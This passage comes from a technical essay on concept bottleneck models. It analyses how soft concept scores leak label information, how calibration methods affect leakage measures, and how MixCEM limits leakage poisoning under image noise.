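A designer could correct this by replacing the two scores with the four shares for cats and dogs, which would improve the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.075. But each of the four values belongs to only one kind of animal, so a label predictor could now identify every cat and dog. Leakage would rise from zero to 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concept is known.

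A concept predictor doesn't receive the label, but it can often recognize the animal in the photograph. If it uses the animal's identity to estimate the chance of a collar, it makes the same correction.

### The conflict between calibration and equal average scores

This is an instance of a general conflict, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved for scores that estimate, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again. They wrote during a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used on criminal defendants in the United States. Critics had shown that its errors tended to overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white ones. Defenders had replied that its probabilities were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues turned these positions into three conditions:

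- Calibration within groups: among the people in a group who receive a score of v, a fraction v have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in every group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in each group.

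Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also applies to concept models, which they do not discuss, if we replace their groups with labels and their outcome with the true concept. Among inputs with a given label, let π be the share that have the concept, u the average score of those that have it, and v the average score of those that don't.

1. Suppose the scores are calibrated within each label. The average score for the label then equals π, so πu + (1 − π)v = π. Rearranging gives v = (π / (1 − π)) · (1 − u).
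2. Suppose the scores also do not leak. Among inputs with the same true concept, the scores then have the same distribution for cats and dogs, so u and v are the same for both.
3. If π differs between cats and dogs, so does π / (1 − π). The equation can then hold for both animals only if u = 1 and v = 0.
4. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every input with the concept must have a score of 1, and every input without it a score of 0. The prediction is perfect.

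So if a concept is more common under one label than another, and the concept predictor is imperfect, scores that are calibrated within each label must leak. In the corrected third example, the average score for animals with a collar is 0.91 for cats and 0.63 for dogs. For animals without a collar, it is 0.37 for cats and 0.09 for dogs.

Scores can have equal averages and still leak through some other difference in their distributions. Equal base rates don't prevent leakage either. In the first example, the scores are calibrated within each label and collars are equally common among cats and dogs, yet the scores leak a full bit.

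### When the result applies

The proof assumes exact calibration and that each label has some inputs with the concept and some without it. Small calibration errors do not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

The proof also covers only one concept. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition takes all the true concepts as known, so with several concepts the argument has to hold among inputs that share the same values for all the other concepts. If those other concepts already determine the label, the collar score cannot leak anything more about it. More generally, a complete concept set rules out leakage by this definition, because scores computed from the image cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. The failed interventions that Havasi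 and colleagues observed with concept sets they had measured as complete would therefore not count as leakage under this definition.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee calibration within each label, as the third example shows. An ideal concept predictor, which gives every image its correct probability, is calibrated within each label provided that the label adds no information about the concept beyond what the image already gives. Among photographs that this predictor scores at 0.7 for a collar, the cats and the dogs would then each have a 70% chance of wearing one.

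The condition holds whenever the image makes the label certain. Almudévar and colleagues assume it in their general model of the data, in which the label depends only on the input. An ideal concept predictor must therefore leak if the animals are recognizable, the concept is more common in one kind than in the other, and the concept is uncertain in some photographs. Better training would not prevent this leakage unless it removed all of that uncertainty.

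The condition can fail on the standard CUB bird data, where the species determines every concept label. A blurred photograph can leave both the species and a concept uncertain. An ideal predictor would then be calibrated overall but not within each species, and the theorem would not establish whether it leaks.

### Whether honest uncertainty counts as leakage

One can object that the first example contains no leakage, because the cats' score of 0.5 is the true probability of a collar and a user who reads it that way is not misled. On this view, the label predictor merely uses legitimate uncertainty.

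*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection some support. It describes leaking scores as encoding "more information than solely the probability of concept presence". The scores in the first example encode only that probability, so they would not leak by this description. But the paper measures leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), as Ragkousis and Parbhoo do, and this measure gives one bit for those scores.

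This conflict does not show up in the simulated data that Makonnen and colleagues use to test their measure. They draw each true concept at random from a known probability and create leakage by adding to the scores a separate term that also affects the label. Without that term, the label depends only on the true concepts, so once those are known, uncertainty about a concept gives no further information about the label. There is then no leakage under either their wording or their formula.

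*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* supports the objection more openly. It describes its soft concepts as free of leaked information, even though uncertainty about the concept reveals the label in its overlapping blobs.

Other definitions do count the first example as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the label accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best predictor that uses the true concepts. In the first example, the best accuracy is 50% with the true concept and 100% with the scores, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares linear classifiers trained on predicted and true concepts, so its measure would detect only the part of the leak that a single cut-off can use.

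| Definition of leakage | First example | Second example | Third example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the label beyond the true concept | 1 bit | None | None |
| Label accuracy beyond the best possible with the true concept | 50 points | None | None |
| Information beyond the probability of the concept | None | None | None |
| Information about the input beyond the true concept | Yes | None | Yes, if the errors depend on the image |

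The last row gives the strictest definition, from Almudévar and colleagues. An ordinary concept predictor computes its score deterministically from the image, so it can meet this definition only if all images with the same true concept value receive the same score. A calibrated predictor can do that only by being perfect or by giving every image the same probability. Any other expression of uncertainty counts as leakage, even if it is unrelated to the label.

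Their training method shows how hard it is to enforce this standard on ambiguous images. It penalizes the squared distance between a concept's representation and a target of +3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. This penalty alone is smallest at a representation of 0 for an image with a 50% chance of a collar, −1.8 for a 20% chance, and +1.8 for an 80% chance, so cats and dogs still receive different values. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, but a label predictor could still classify about 75% of the animals correctly from the noisy values.

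Hard CBMs that average over sampled concepts provide a useful test of what legitimate uncertainty can contribute, because they use a concept's probability only to weight the label predictions. In the first example, cats and dogs are equally likely whether or not the animal wears a collar, so the average is 50% for every photograph, whatever its score. Identifying the cats also requires knowing that collars are hard to see on them, which is a fact about the photographs that the concept "collar" does not contain. By this test, the extra bit is leakage even though the probability is perfectly calibrated.

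The objection is partly right, though. Havasi and colleagues complain that a supervisor can never tell whether a concept score reflects the concept's likely presence or encodes something else. If the scores are calibrated, the supervisor can at least treat them as probabilities, since 0.5 means an even chance that the concept is present. A decision tree, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo use as their label predictor, could even show the rule from the first example: predict "cat" if the probability of a collar is between 0.35 and 0.65. A user could read this rule, but setting the collar concept to its true value would still ruin the prediction.

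There is little experimental evidence on whether leakage measures give a model a worse score for expressing its uncertainty accurately. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four models, including ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors to express uncertainty. ProbCBM had the highest leakage of the four, both about the label (0.108, compared with 0.052 for a standard CBM) and between concepts (0.041, compared with 0.012).

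The use of vectors, rather than uncertainty, could explain most of the difference, because a concept embedding model, which also uses vectors but doesn't represent uncertainty in this way, leaked almost as much about the label (0.098). The figures also come from a single training run. A fourth model scored close to zero on both measures because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts.

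### Useful information in a separate channel

Espinosa Zarlenga calls the leakage he considers worth having "benign." He divides each representation into a part that an intervention changes and a residual part that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if the residual parts hold the label information that the true concepts lack and each changeable part carries what its concept contributes to the label.

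The calibrated scores in the first example fail this definition. Each score is a single number that an intervention overwrites completely, leaving no residual part to hold the extra bit. Correcting a concept can therefore make the prediction worse, even if we call the uncertainty legitimate.

His experiments instead put the extra information in 500 unlabelled values that interventions do not touch. He added these values to a model trained on the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. An additional loss rewarded correct label predictions when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. The model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM with the same concepts. Its concept predictions were about equally good, with an AUC of 93.7% compared with 93.9%, and it benefited more from interventions.

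He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' linear label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points matched on 4.5, while the model without the additional loss matched the independent CBM on 2.0. The additional loss therefore seems to have made the model use its concepts much as an ordinary CBM does. But the 500 other values have no names, so a user still cannot see what produced most of the gain in accuracy.

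## Measuring whether calibration reduces leakage or hides it

In an earlier example, Platt scaling made a frozen label predictor classify every animal as a dog, although the concept scores still distinguished cats from dogs perfectly. Testing whether calibration has reduced leakage or only hidden it therefore requires a measure of the information in the concept scores that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

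Temperature scaling can change some estimates of mutual information even when no information is lost. One simple estimator sorts the scores into fixed bins and counts the labels in each bin. Suppose there are ten bins of equal width, cats and dogs are equally common, and the "fur" score is always 0.82 for cats and 0.78 for dogs. The two scores fall into different bins, so the estimate is one bit. A temperature of 2 turns them into 0.68 and 0.65, which share a bin, so the estimate drops to zero. The estimate can also rise. Scores of 0.96 and 0.94 share a bin, but the same temperature turns them into 0.830 and 0.798, which fall into different bins, so the estimate goes from zero to one bit.

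One safeguard is to replace each concept's scores with their ranks before estimating leakage. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, keep the order of inputs within a concept, so they leave the ranks unchanged. If isotonic regression merges some scores, the merged inputs share a rank.

### Information in each concept and between concepts

Parisini and colleagues turn their two kinds of leakage into two scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

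CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the predicted concept, c_i its true value, and H(y) the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits. With four equally common labels, H(y) is 2 bits. If the true concept carries 0.5 bits about the label and the predicted one 0.9, CTL_i is 0.2. The model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares two concepts, i and j:

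ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) · H(c_j)))

The model's ICL is the average over all pairs.

An invertible rescaling of each concept leaves CTL unchanged, because it preserves I(ĉ_i; y) and does not affect the other terms. It can change ICL, which divides by the entropy of the scores. For a continuous score, the usual definition of entropy depends on scale, and halving every logit lowers it by one bit. If two scores share 0.6 bits and each has an entropy of 3 bits, the first ratio in the formula is 0.20. A temperature of 2 lowers each entropy to 2 bits and raises the ratio to 0.30, so ICL rises although the scores reveal no more about each other.

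This problem disappears if the software computes a score's entropy as the score's mutual information with itself. Parisini and colleagues use this identity to show that a concept has no leakage with itself. A nearest-neighbour estimate of this mutual information depends only on the number of inputs and neighbours, as long as no two scores are equal. Anyone who uses ICL to test calibration should check whether the code computes entropy this way.

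Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method instead of fixed bins. For each input, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour in both quantities together, then counts the inputs within that distance on each quantity alone. Lower counts mean that the two quantities carry more information about each other. Dividing all logits by one temperature scales every distance between them equally, so the result does not change. If the method uses probabilities, temperature scaling can change which inputs are nearest. For example, 0.90 is closer to 0.96 than to 0.80, but a temperature of 3 turns 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96 into 0.614, 0.675 and 0.743, and the middle value is then closer to the lowest. On a large test set, such changes should mostly average out.

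This estimator works less well on isotonic and thresholded scores, which can give hundreds of inputs the same value. The distance to the third neighbour on that score is then zero, and the estimator's counts become meaningless. When a score takes only a few values, it is safer to count how often each label occurs at each value.

CTL can also be low even when the concept predictor leaks information. Suppose the true concept carries 0.50 bits about the label, and an inaccurate predictor recovers only 0.30 bits of this but leaks another 0.15. The total of 0.45 is below 0.50, so CTL is zero. Isotonic regression can lower CTL in a similar way, because merging scores can discard information about the concept itself. A fall in CTL after isotonic regression therefore need not mean that the leaked information is gone.

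### The intervention score

Parisini and colleagues tested the two scores by comparing them with how much leakage harms interventions. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained and tested on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the CBM's own label predictor after a user has corrected every concept. Across six synthetic data sets, with 60 or 70 trained models each, the intervention score's correlation with CTL ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and with ICL from 0.48 to 0.86.

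An older measure, the oracle impurity score, did worse, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.82. Computing it requires training a small neural network for every pair of concepts to predict one concept from the other's score. The result was clearly above zero even for hard CBMs. It also varied so much between repeated evaluations of the same model that it often could not separate a leaky model from a clean one. That much noise would make a comparison of leakage before and after calibration unreliable.

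The intervention score can also miss the effects of calibration. If a CBM passes probabilities to a frozen label predictor, post-hoc calibration cannot change the score, because the label predictor receives only true values once the user has corrected every concept. If the CBM passes logits instead, calibration can change the score only through the values that stand for "present" and "absent". Calibration can still affect the results when only some concepts have been corrected, so an experiment has to report the whole intervention curve.

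### Information given the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage from all concepts together, as I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

1. Train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts.
2. Train a second to predict it from the true concepts and the predicted ones.
3. Compute each classifier's average log loss on test data, which is the average of −log of the probability it gave to the correct label.
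4. Subtract the second loss from the first.

The exact leakage does not change under an invertible rescaling of the concept probabilities, but its estimate can. A classifier's log loss accurately estimates the label's uncertainty only if the classifier is optimal, and otherwise tends to be too high. Suppose the label has 0.60 bits of uncertainty given the true concepts and 0.50 given both the true and predicted concepts, so leakage is 0.10 bits. If the loss is 0.02 bits too high for the classifier that uses only the true concepts, and 0.15 bits too high for the one that uses both because it has more inputs, the estimate is 0.62 − 0.65 = −0.03 bits. Recalibrating the predicted concepts may make the second classifier easier or harder to train, which would look like a change in leakage.

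Makonnen and colleagues got some negative estimates, mostly from random forests. They tested three types of classifier on synthetic data at 30 levels of leakage, with 500 to 10,000 examples and 50 or 200 concepts. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, tracked the true level most reliably. It also suits comparisons of scores before and after calibration, because a decision tree only compares a score with a cut-off, and an order-preserving rescaling moves the scores and the possible cut-offs together. The trees can therefore divide the training inputs exactly as before, and only test inputs that fall between two neighbouring training values can end up on the other side of a cut-off. Rescaling can affect a small neural network, the third type, because how well it trains depends on the size of its inputs.

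The paper uses temperature scaling on the two classifiers that estimate leakage, because an overconfident classifier has a high log loss, which would make the remaining uncertainty look too large. It doesn't use temperature scaling on the concepts, so its results don't show how calibrating them affects leakage.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate the same quantity with decision trees. They first fit a tree to the true concepts. Each of its leaves holds examples that this tree can't separate further. For each leaf they fit another tree, this time using the calibrated probabilities of the concepts that led to the leaf and the true values of the rest. The second tree has the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so it can't split further merely because it is allowed smaller groups. If it splits n examples into groups of n₁ and n₂ using a soft concept, the leakage at that split is the information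 gain

IG = H(y) − (n₁/n) · H(y₁) − (n₂/n) · H(y₂)

where H(y), H(y₁) and H(y₂) are the label entropies before the split and in each group. In an invented example, a leaf holds 100 cats and 100 dogs, and a cut-off of 0.7 on "collar" puts 80 cats and 20 dogs on one side and the rest on the other. The gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

These gains also depend only on the order of the scores, so Platt scaling cannot change them on the data used to build the tree. Temperature scaling can change them if the concepts are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model gives one digit probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for "long", "medium" and "short", and gives another digit 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. The second digit scores higher on "long", but after scaling with a temperature of 2, the values for "long" are 0.47 and 0.42, so the first digit scores higher. The three probabilities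 together contain the same information as before, but a split on one of them may capture more or less of it.

The number of leaky splits also depends on the minimum leaf size. When predicting intensive-care patients' survival from hospital records, Ragkousis and Parbhoo found one leaky split with a minimum of 150 patients per leaf, none with 70 or 50, and two with 30. With smaller leaves, the first tree could use a second true concept instead of the soft one. Comparisons should therefore use the same minimum leaf size.

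Both methods are limited on the standard bird data because the 112 majority-vote concepts are a complete set, so I(y; ĉ | c) is zero before and after any calibration. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the concepts for their main bird experiment, and the total leakage they measured fell as they put more back.

### Linear classifiers and surplus accuracy

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses label predictions instead of mutual information. It sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the same true concepts. The gap is the difference in their F1 scores (the F1 score combines how many positives a classifier finds with how many of its positive answers are right). Then

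LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k · Z), with Z = 1 − the average F1 score on true concepts

Suppose there are three concepts, with F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 on true concepts and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85 on predicted concepts. The positive gaps add up to 0.35, Z is 1/3, and LEAK is 0.35. The method relies on the assumption that concepts unrelated to the label should predict it badly, so good predictions from them must come from leaked information.

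LEAK can change even if the concept outputs still carry the same information. In the earlier example of a cat halfway between two dogs, a temperature of 2 let a linear classifier separate the cat from the dogs. The paper notes that a linear layer can miss non-linear information that one concept carries about another. Giving each concept a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting removes the effect of rescaling for logits, but not for probabilities, because rescaling the logits changes the probabilities non-linearly.

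*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage by surplus accuracy, which is how much more accurately the label can be predicted from the model's concept probabilities than from the true concepts. An invertible rescaling of the probabilities doesn't change surplus accuracy for the best possible predictor, but it may change it for a particular type of classifier. Surplus accuracy can also be zero when there is leakage. For example, if 10% of patients have a disease and a leaked signal raises the probability to 40% for some patients, "healthy" is still the best guess for everyone, so accuracy stays at 90%.

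Measured leakage also depends on which baseline predictor is used. In one experiment by Parisini and colleagues, the label was a non-linear function of six true concepts of rendered objects. A linear label predictor was right 85.9% of the time with the true concepts, while soft CBMs with a linear label predictor reached 99.8%, a surplus of 14 points. There is no surplus over the best possible predictor, because the true concepts determine the label completely, and I(y; ĉ | c) is zero for the same reason. The concept scores evidently encoded the results of some computation that the linear predictor could not do. CTL tends to detect this, but I(y; ĉ | c) cannot, so calibration might appear to reduce leakage as measured by CTL while the conditional measure stays at zero.

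### What existing experiments suggest

No published study appears to have measured leakage in an ordinary CBM both before and after post-hoc calibration. The closest evidence comes from Ragkousis and Parbhoo, who measured it only after calibration. On digits described by length, thickness and width, a decision tree using the true concepts left fifteen groups that it could not divide further. With temperature-scaled probabilities, the tree could split three of those groups, with information gains of up to 0.230 bits, and accuracy in one group rose from 45% to 58%.

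Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a similar split on the bird photographs after Platt scaling. Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers had the same values for all the concepts along one path of the tree, but the calibrated probability of a solid breast pattern was below 0.7 for the red-bellied birds and higher for most of the red-headed ones. They suggest that the breast of a red-headed woodpecker is plain white, while that of a red-bellied one often has orange dots. The calibrated probability reflected this difference, which was missing from the concept labels. So leakage can survive calibration in a trained model, but these results don't show how much leakage there was before calibration.

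In the digit group with the gain of 0.230 bits, Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured 0.968 bits with uncalibrated scores from a jointly trained model. This comparison does not show whether calibration reduces leakage. The difference could come from calibration, but joint training is the more likely cause because it rewards leakage directly.

Comparing calibration and leakage across models is no more conclusive. The table lists the LEAK values from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* beside the calibration errors (ECCE-R) that Debole and colleagues reported for the same types of model.

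| Model | Objects: calibration error | Objects: LEAK | Faces: calibration error | Faces: LEAK | Birds: calibration error | Birds: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised CBM | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

On the rendered objects, models with worse calibration leak more. LaBo breaks this pattern on the faces, and there is no pattern on the birds because LaBo has by far the largest calibration error but the lowest LEAK. The figures come from separate papers and cover only four models, so this is weak evidence in any direction.

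Even a strong correlation between miscalibration and leakage would not show that calibration removes leakage, because a third factor, such as joint training, can cause both. Joint training seems to have done so in the bird model of Saralajew and colleagues. Correcting the probabilities afterwards would not undo what the concept predictor has learned.

Parisini and colleagues looked for causes of leakage more systematically and found four: too small a weight λ on the concept loss, an incomplete concept set, a label predictor too simple for the task, and scores that can express more than the concepts require. Incomplete sets increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and overly simple label predictors did so in seven of nine. Raising λ lowered leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. They did not test miscalibration as a cause.

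Their fourth cause is still relevant to it. With the same λ, CBMs that passed on logits leaked more than CBMs that passed on probabilities. In one pair with λ = 5, both models had concept accuracy above 99% and label accuracy of about 99%, but the intervention score was 0.000 for the model with probabilities and 0.301 for the one with logits. Some of that damage may come from the values chosen to represent corrected logits, but CTL and ICL were also higher for the logit model.

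This result is consistent with the invertibility proof, because the proof applies to scores that are already trained, whereas these models learned their scores together with the label predictor. Two high logits can be far apart and still give almost equal probabilities. A label predictor that receives probabilities can hardly use that difference, so training does little to create it. The scale of the scores can therefore affect leakage during joint training, even though changing the scale afterwards cannot.

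In another pair, calibration might have removed the leakage. Two soft CBMs for rendered objects, with λ = 0.1 and 0.01, both predicted concepts and labels with an accuracy of 1.000. When Parisini and colleagues corrected every concept, the first model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. The second model's scores separated present from absent concepts almost perfectly, so isotonic regression would return probabilities close to 0 or 1 and erase the extra label information in the scores. The frozen label predictor would then probably fail as badly as it did after the corrections, but a retrained one could reach 100% from the concepts alone.

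### Replacing a model's scores with its own answers

*Measuring What Matters* contains a test that comes close to separating a concept's value from the extra detail in its score. The task is to tell two types of fictional robot apart by their body parts, using a rule the researchers set. When the concept labels came from the image-text model CLIP, a CBM was right 71.9% of the time, but this fell to 53.6% after users replaced its uncertain concept values with the true ones.

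To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't correct any mistakes, since a score of 0.8 already means "present", but accuracy still dropped by a similar amount. The researchers concluded that the models rely on leaked information in the scores. The accuracy of ProbCBM, which represents uncertainty about each concept, also fell, from 82.1% to 73.8% after corrections. When the concept labels were accurate, however, every type of model gained more from the true values than from its own rounded scores.

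This is good evidence that the models rely on more than yes-or-no answers, but the label predictors were frozen, so rounding may have lowered accuracy for another reason. A label predictor trained only on scores between 0.3 and 0.7 may fail on zeros and ones because they are unfamiliar, even if the scores never leaked. Such a mismatch is plausible here because the CBM learned from CLIP's similarity scores. Retraining the label predictor on the rounded answers would separate the two explanations, since accuracy would recover if unfamiliar inputs had caused the drop but not if the lost detail had.

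### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would combine that retraining step with the different calibration methods.

1. Train soft CBMs sequentially and jointly, with several values of λ and at least ten runs each, then freeze the concept predictors.
2. Divide the remaining images into three sets: one to fit the calibration maps, one to train new label predictors and leakage estimators, and one for testing.
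3. Produce five versions of each model's concept scores: raw, temperature-scaled, Platt-scaled, isotonic (with a step function) and thresholded.
4. Give each version to the frozen label predictor, a retrained linear one and a retrained flexible one, such as XGBoost.
5. For each version, estimate CTL and I(y; ĉ | c), and record label accuracy as a user corrects no concepts, one, two and so on up to all of them.

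The dataset should have an incomplete concept set and include concepts that cannot be determined with certainty from the images. The bird dataset with 45 concepts would be suitable, ideally with concept labels for each photograph. The dataset of rendered objects would be a useful contrast because its concepts are almost perfectly predictable.

An invented example has 500 cats, 500 dogs and one concept, "collar". Cases A and B have the same raw scores but different true shares of animals with a collar.

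| Animals | Photographs | Raw score | Share with a collar, case A | Share with a collar, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 250 | 0.20 | 25% | 10% |
| Dogs | 250 | 0.30 | 25% | 30% |
| Dogs | 250 | 0.60 | 75% | 70% |
| Cats | 250 | 0.70 | 75% | 90% |

In both cases half of the cats and half of the dogs wear a collar, so the true concept doesn't help predict the label, but the raw score determines it. In case A, the difference between cat and dog scores comes entirely from miscalibration, since a cat with a score of 0.70 is no more likely to wear a collar than a dog with 0.60. In case B, the difference in scores reflects a real difference in probability.

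Suppose a flexible label predictor trained on the raw scores has learned to predict "cat" when the score is below 0.25 or above 0.65. With unlimited data for fitting the calibration maps, the results would be as follows.

| Scores | Frozen, A | Frozen, B | Retrained linear, A | Retrained linear, B | Retrained flexible, A | Retrained flexible, B | Leakage in bits, A | Leakage in bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
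| Raw | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Platt | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Thresholded | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.05 |

Temperature scaling in case B is the clearest example of hidden leakage. The best temperature is about 0.6, which changes the four scores to 0.09, 0.20, 0.66 and 0.80. The scores for both groups of dogs now fall in the range that the frozen label predictor classifies as "cat", so its accuracy drops to 50%. Retraining the predictor restores 100% accuracy just by moving its two cut-offs.

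If calibration hides leakage, the frozen label predictor should lose accuracy while the retrained flexible one keeps it, and the leakage estimates should stay the same. If calibration removes leakage because the leaked information was miscalibration, isotonic regression should lower both the estimates and the retrained flexible predictor's accuracy, as in case A. If the leaked information is genuine uncertainty about the concepts, only thresholding should lower both by much, as in case B. Real models probably leak both kinds of information. With enough data to fit the isotonic regression, the size of the drop it causes would indicate how much of the leakage is miscalibration.

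Temperature and Platt scaling are controls for the leakage estimates. They can't remove information, so any difference between estimates from the scaled and raw scores shows how noisy the estimator is. A drop after isotonic regression is evidence of reduced leakage only if it is clearly larger than that difference. A second control is to shuffle the predicted scores among images with identical true concepts. Shuffled scores can't leak, so their average estimate measures the estimator's bias when there is no leakage.

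Isotonic regression both merges scores and corrects their values. To separate the two effects, one can keep its groups but assign each group the average raw score of its members instead of the observed share with the concept. If the two versions leak equally, as they must when each version gives every group a different value, any reduction in leakage comes from merging, not from the accuracy of the new probabilities.

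Theory gives the least guidance about the retrained linear predictor. With one concept, its accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but with many concepts, rescaling the scores can make leaked information easier or harder for it to use. The result for this predictor would matter most in practice because many CBMs have linear label predictors.

Intervention curves can also mislead. In case B, correcting the collar concept on every photograph lowers the raw model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, because its label predictor outputs "cat" for both 0 and 1. After temperature scaling, the frozen model's accuracy is 50% with or without corrections. This flat curve can make interventions look harmless, but accuracy doesn't fall only because it was already so low. The intervention score is zero in both versions, since a label predictor trained on the true concept would also be right half of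 the time. An improved curve is therefore a good sign only if accuracy without corrections has not dropped and a retrained label predictor gives a similar curve.

Another check for jointly trained models is to pair the concept predictor from one training run with the label predictor from another. If joint training produced a code for passing extra information through the concept scores, that code should fail with a label predictor from a different run. Incidental leakage, such as a score that depends on how much a nine looks like a four, may carry over. Calibrating both runs first would put their scores on comparable scales, making a scale mismatch a less likely cause of any accuracy loss.

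## Using calibrated uncertainty to limit leaked information

Calibrated probabilities can also be useful in a model designed to leak. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built MixCEM to pass extra information from the image to the label predictor, since an incomplete concept set may not predict the label well on its own. MixCEM passes less of this information when a concept prediction is less certain. Overconfident concept probabilities would let too much through, so the researchers recalibrate these probabilities with Platt scaling.

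### Leakage poisoning

In a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector, leaked information can remain after an intervention. Correcting "fur" to "present" selects the vector for "present", but that vector still depends on the image. Other models use a residual connection that carries image features directly to the label predictor, and interventions don't change those features. Both designs help when new images resemble the training images. On unfamiliar images, the extra information can be wrong, and it continues to distort the label prediction after a user has corrected the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

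The test used CUB bird photographs with up to 10% of the colour values set to their minimum or maximum (one appendix gives 0.1%, probably by mistake). The table shows label accuracy for an ordinary CBM and two post-hoc CBMs, which derive their concept scores from a network already trained on the labels. One of the post-hoc CBMs also has a residual connection.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
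|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual connection | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Correcting every concept in an ordinary CBM replaces all its concept scores with constants, so noise in the image no longer affects the prediction. After all corrections, the residual connection adds almost five points on clean photographs but subtracts more than thirty on noisy ones.

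Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a user has corrected some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. The residual model falls far short of this standard on noisy photographs, because the 112 concepts determine the species.

### Fixed vectors and input-dependent residuals

MixCEM separates what a concept means in general from what the model adds for a particular image.

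1. For each concept, the model learns one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent". These are the same for every image.
2. It computes a residual for each of the two vectors from the image's features.
3. It predicts the concept's probability p from the fixed vectors and the residuals.
4. It multiplies both residuals by w = 1 − H(p) and adds them to the fixed vectors.
5. It mixes the two resulting vectors in the proportions p and 1 − p, and passes the mixture to a linear label predictor.

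Here H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The weight w is 1 when the model is certain and 0 when p is 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose entropy because they found concept predictions were more uncertain on noisy photographs.

In the fifth step, an intervention sets p to 1 or 0. As the paper describes it, w still depends on the original prediction. Recomputing w from the corrected value would instead admit the residual at full strength, because that value has zero entropy.

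Training also prepares the label predictor to work without the residuals. One term in the loss rewards correct labels when the model uses only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. The model drops residuals at random during training. At test time, it averages 50 predictions, each with a different random set of residuals removed.

On clean images, MixCEM keeps most of the benefit of leakage. With 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, it classified 74.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.4% for a concept embedding model and 56.5% for an ordinary CBM. On AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 animal species, MixCEM reached 88.7% with nine of the 85 concepts, compared with 90.1% for the concept embedding model and 76.3% for the CBM.

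Among models with such extra information, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and, for part of the curve, on the CelebA faces. The advantage also held for other changes to the images. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduced test photographs to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the concept embedding model.

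It is unclear how much of this comes from the entropy factor, because none of the paper's ablations removes only that factor. They vary the loss weights, residual dropout, Platt scaling and the use of interventions during training. MixCEM did well on noisy photographs even without residual dropout, but a low weight on the fixed-vector loss made interventions less effective.

### What Platt scaling does to the residuals

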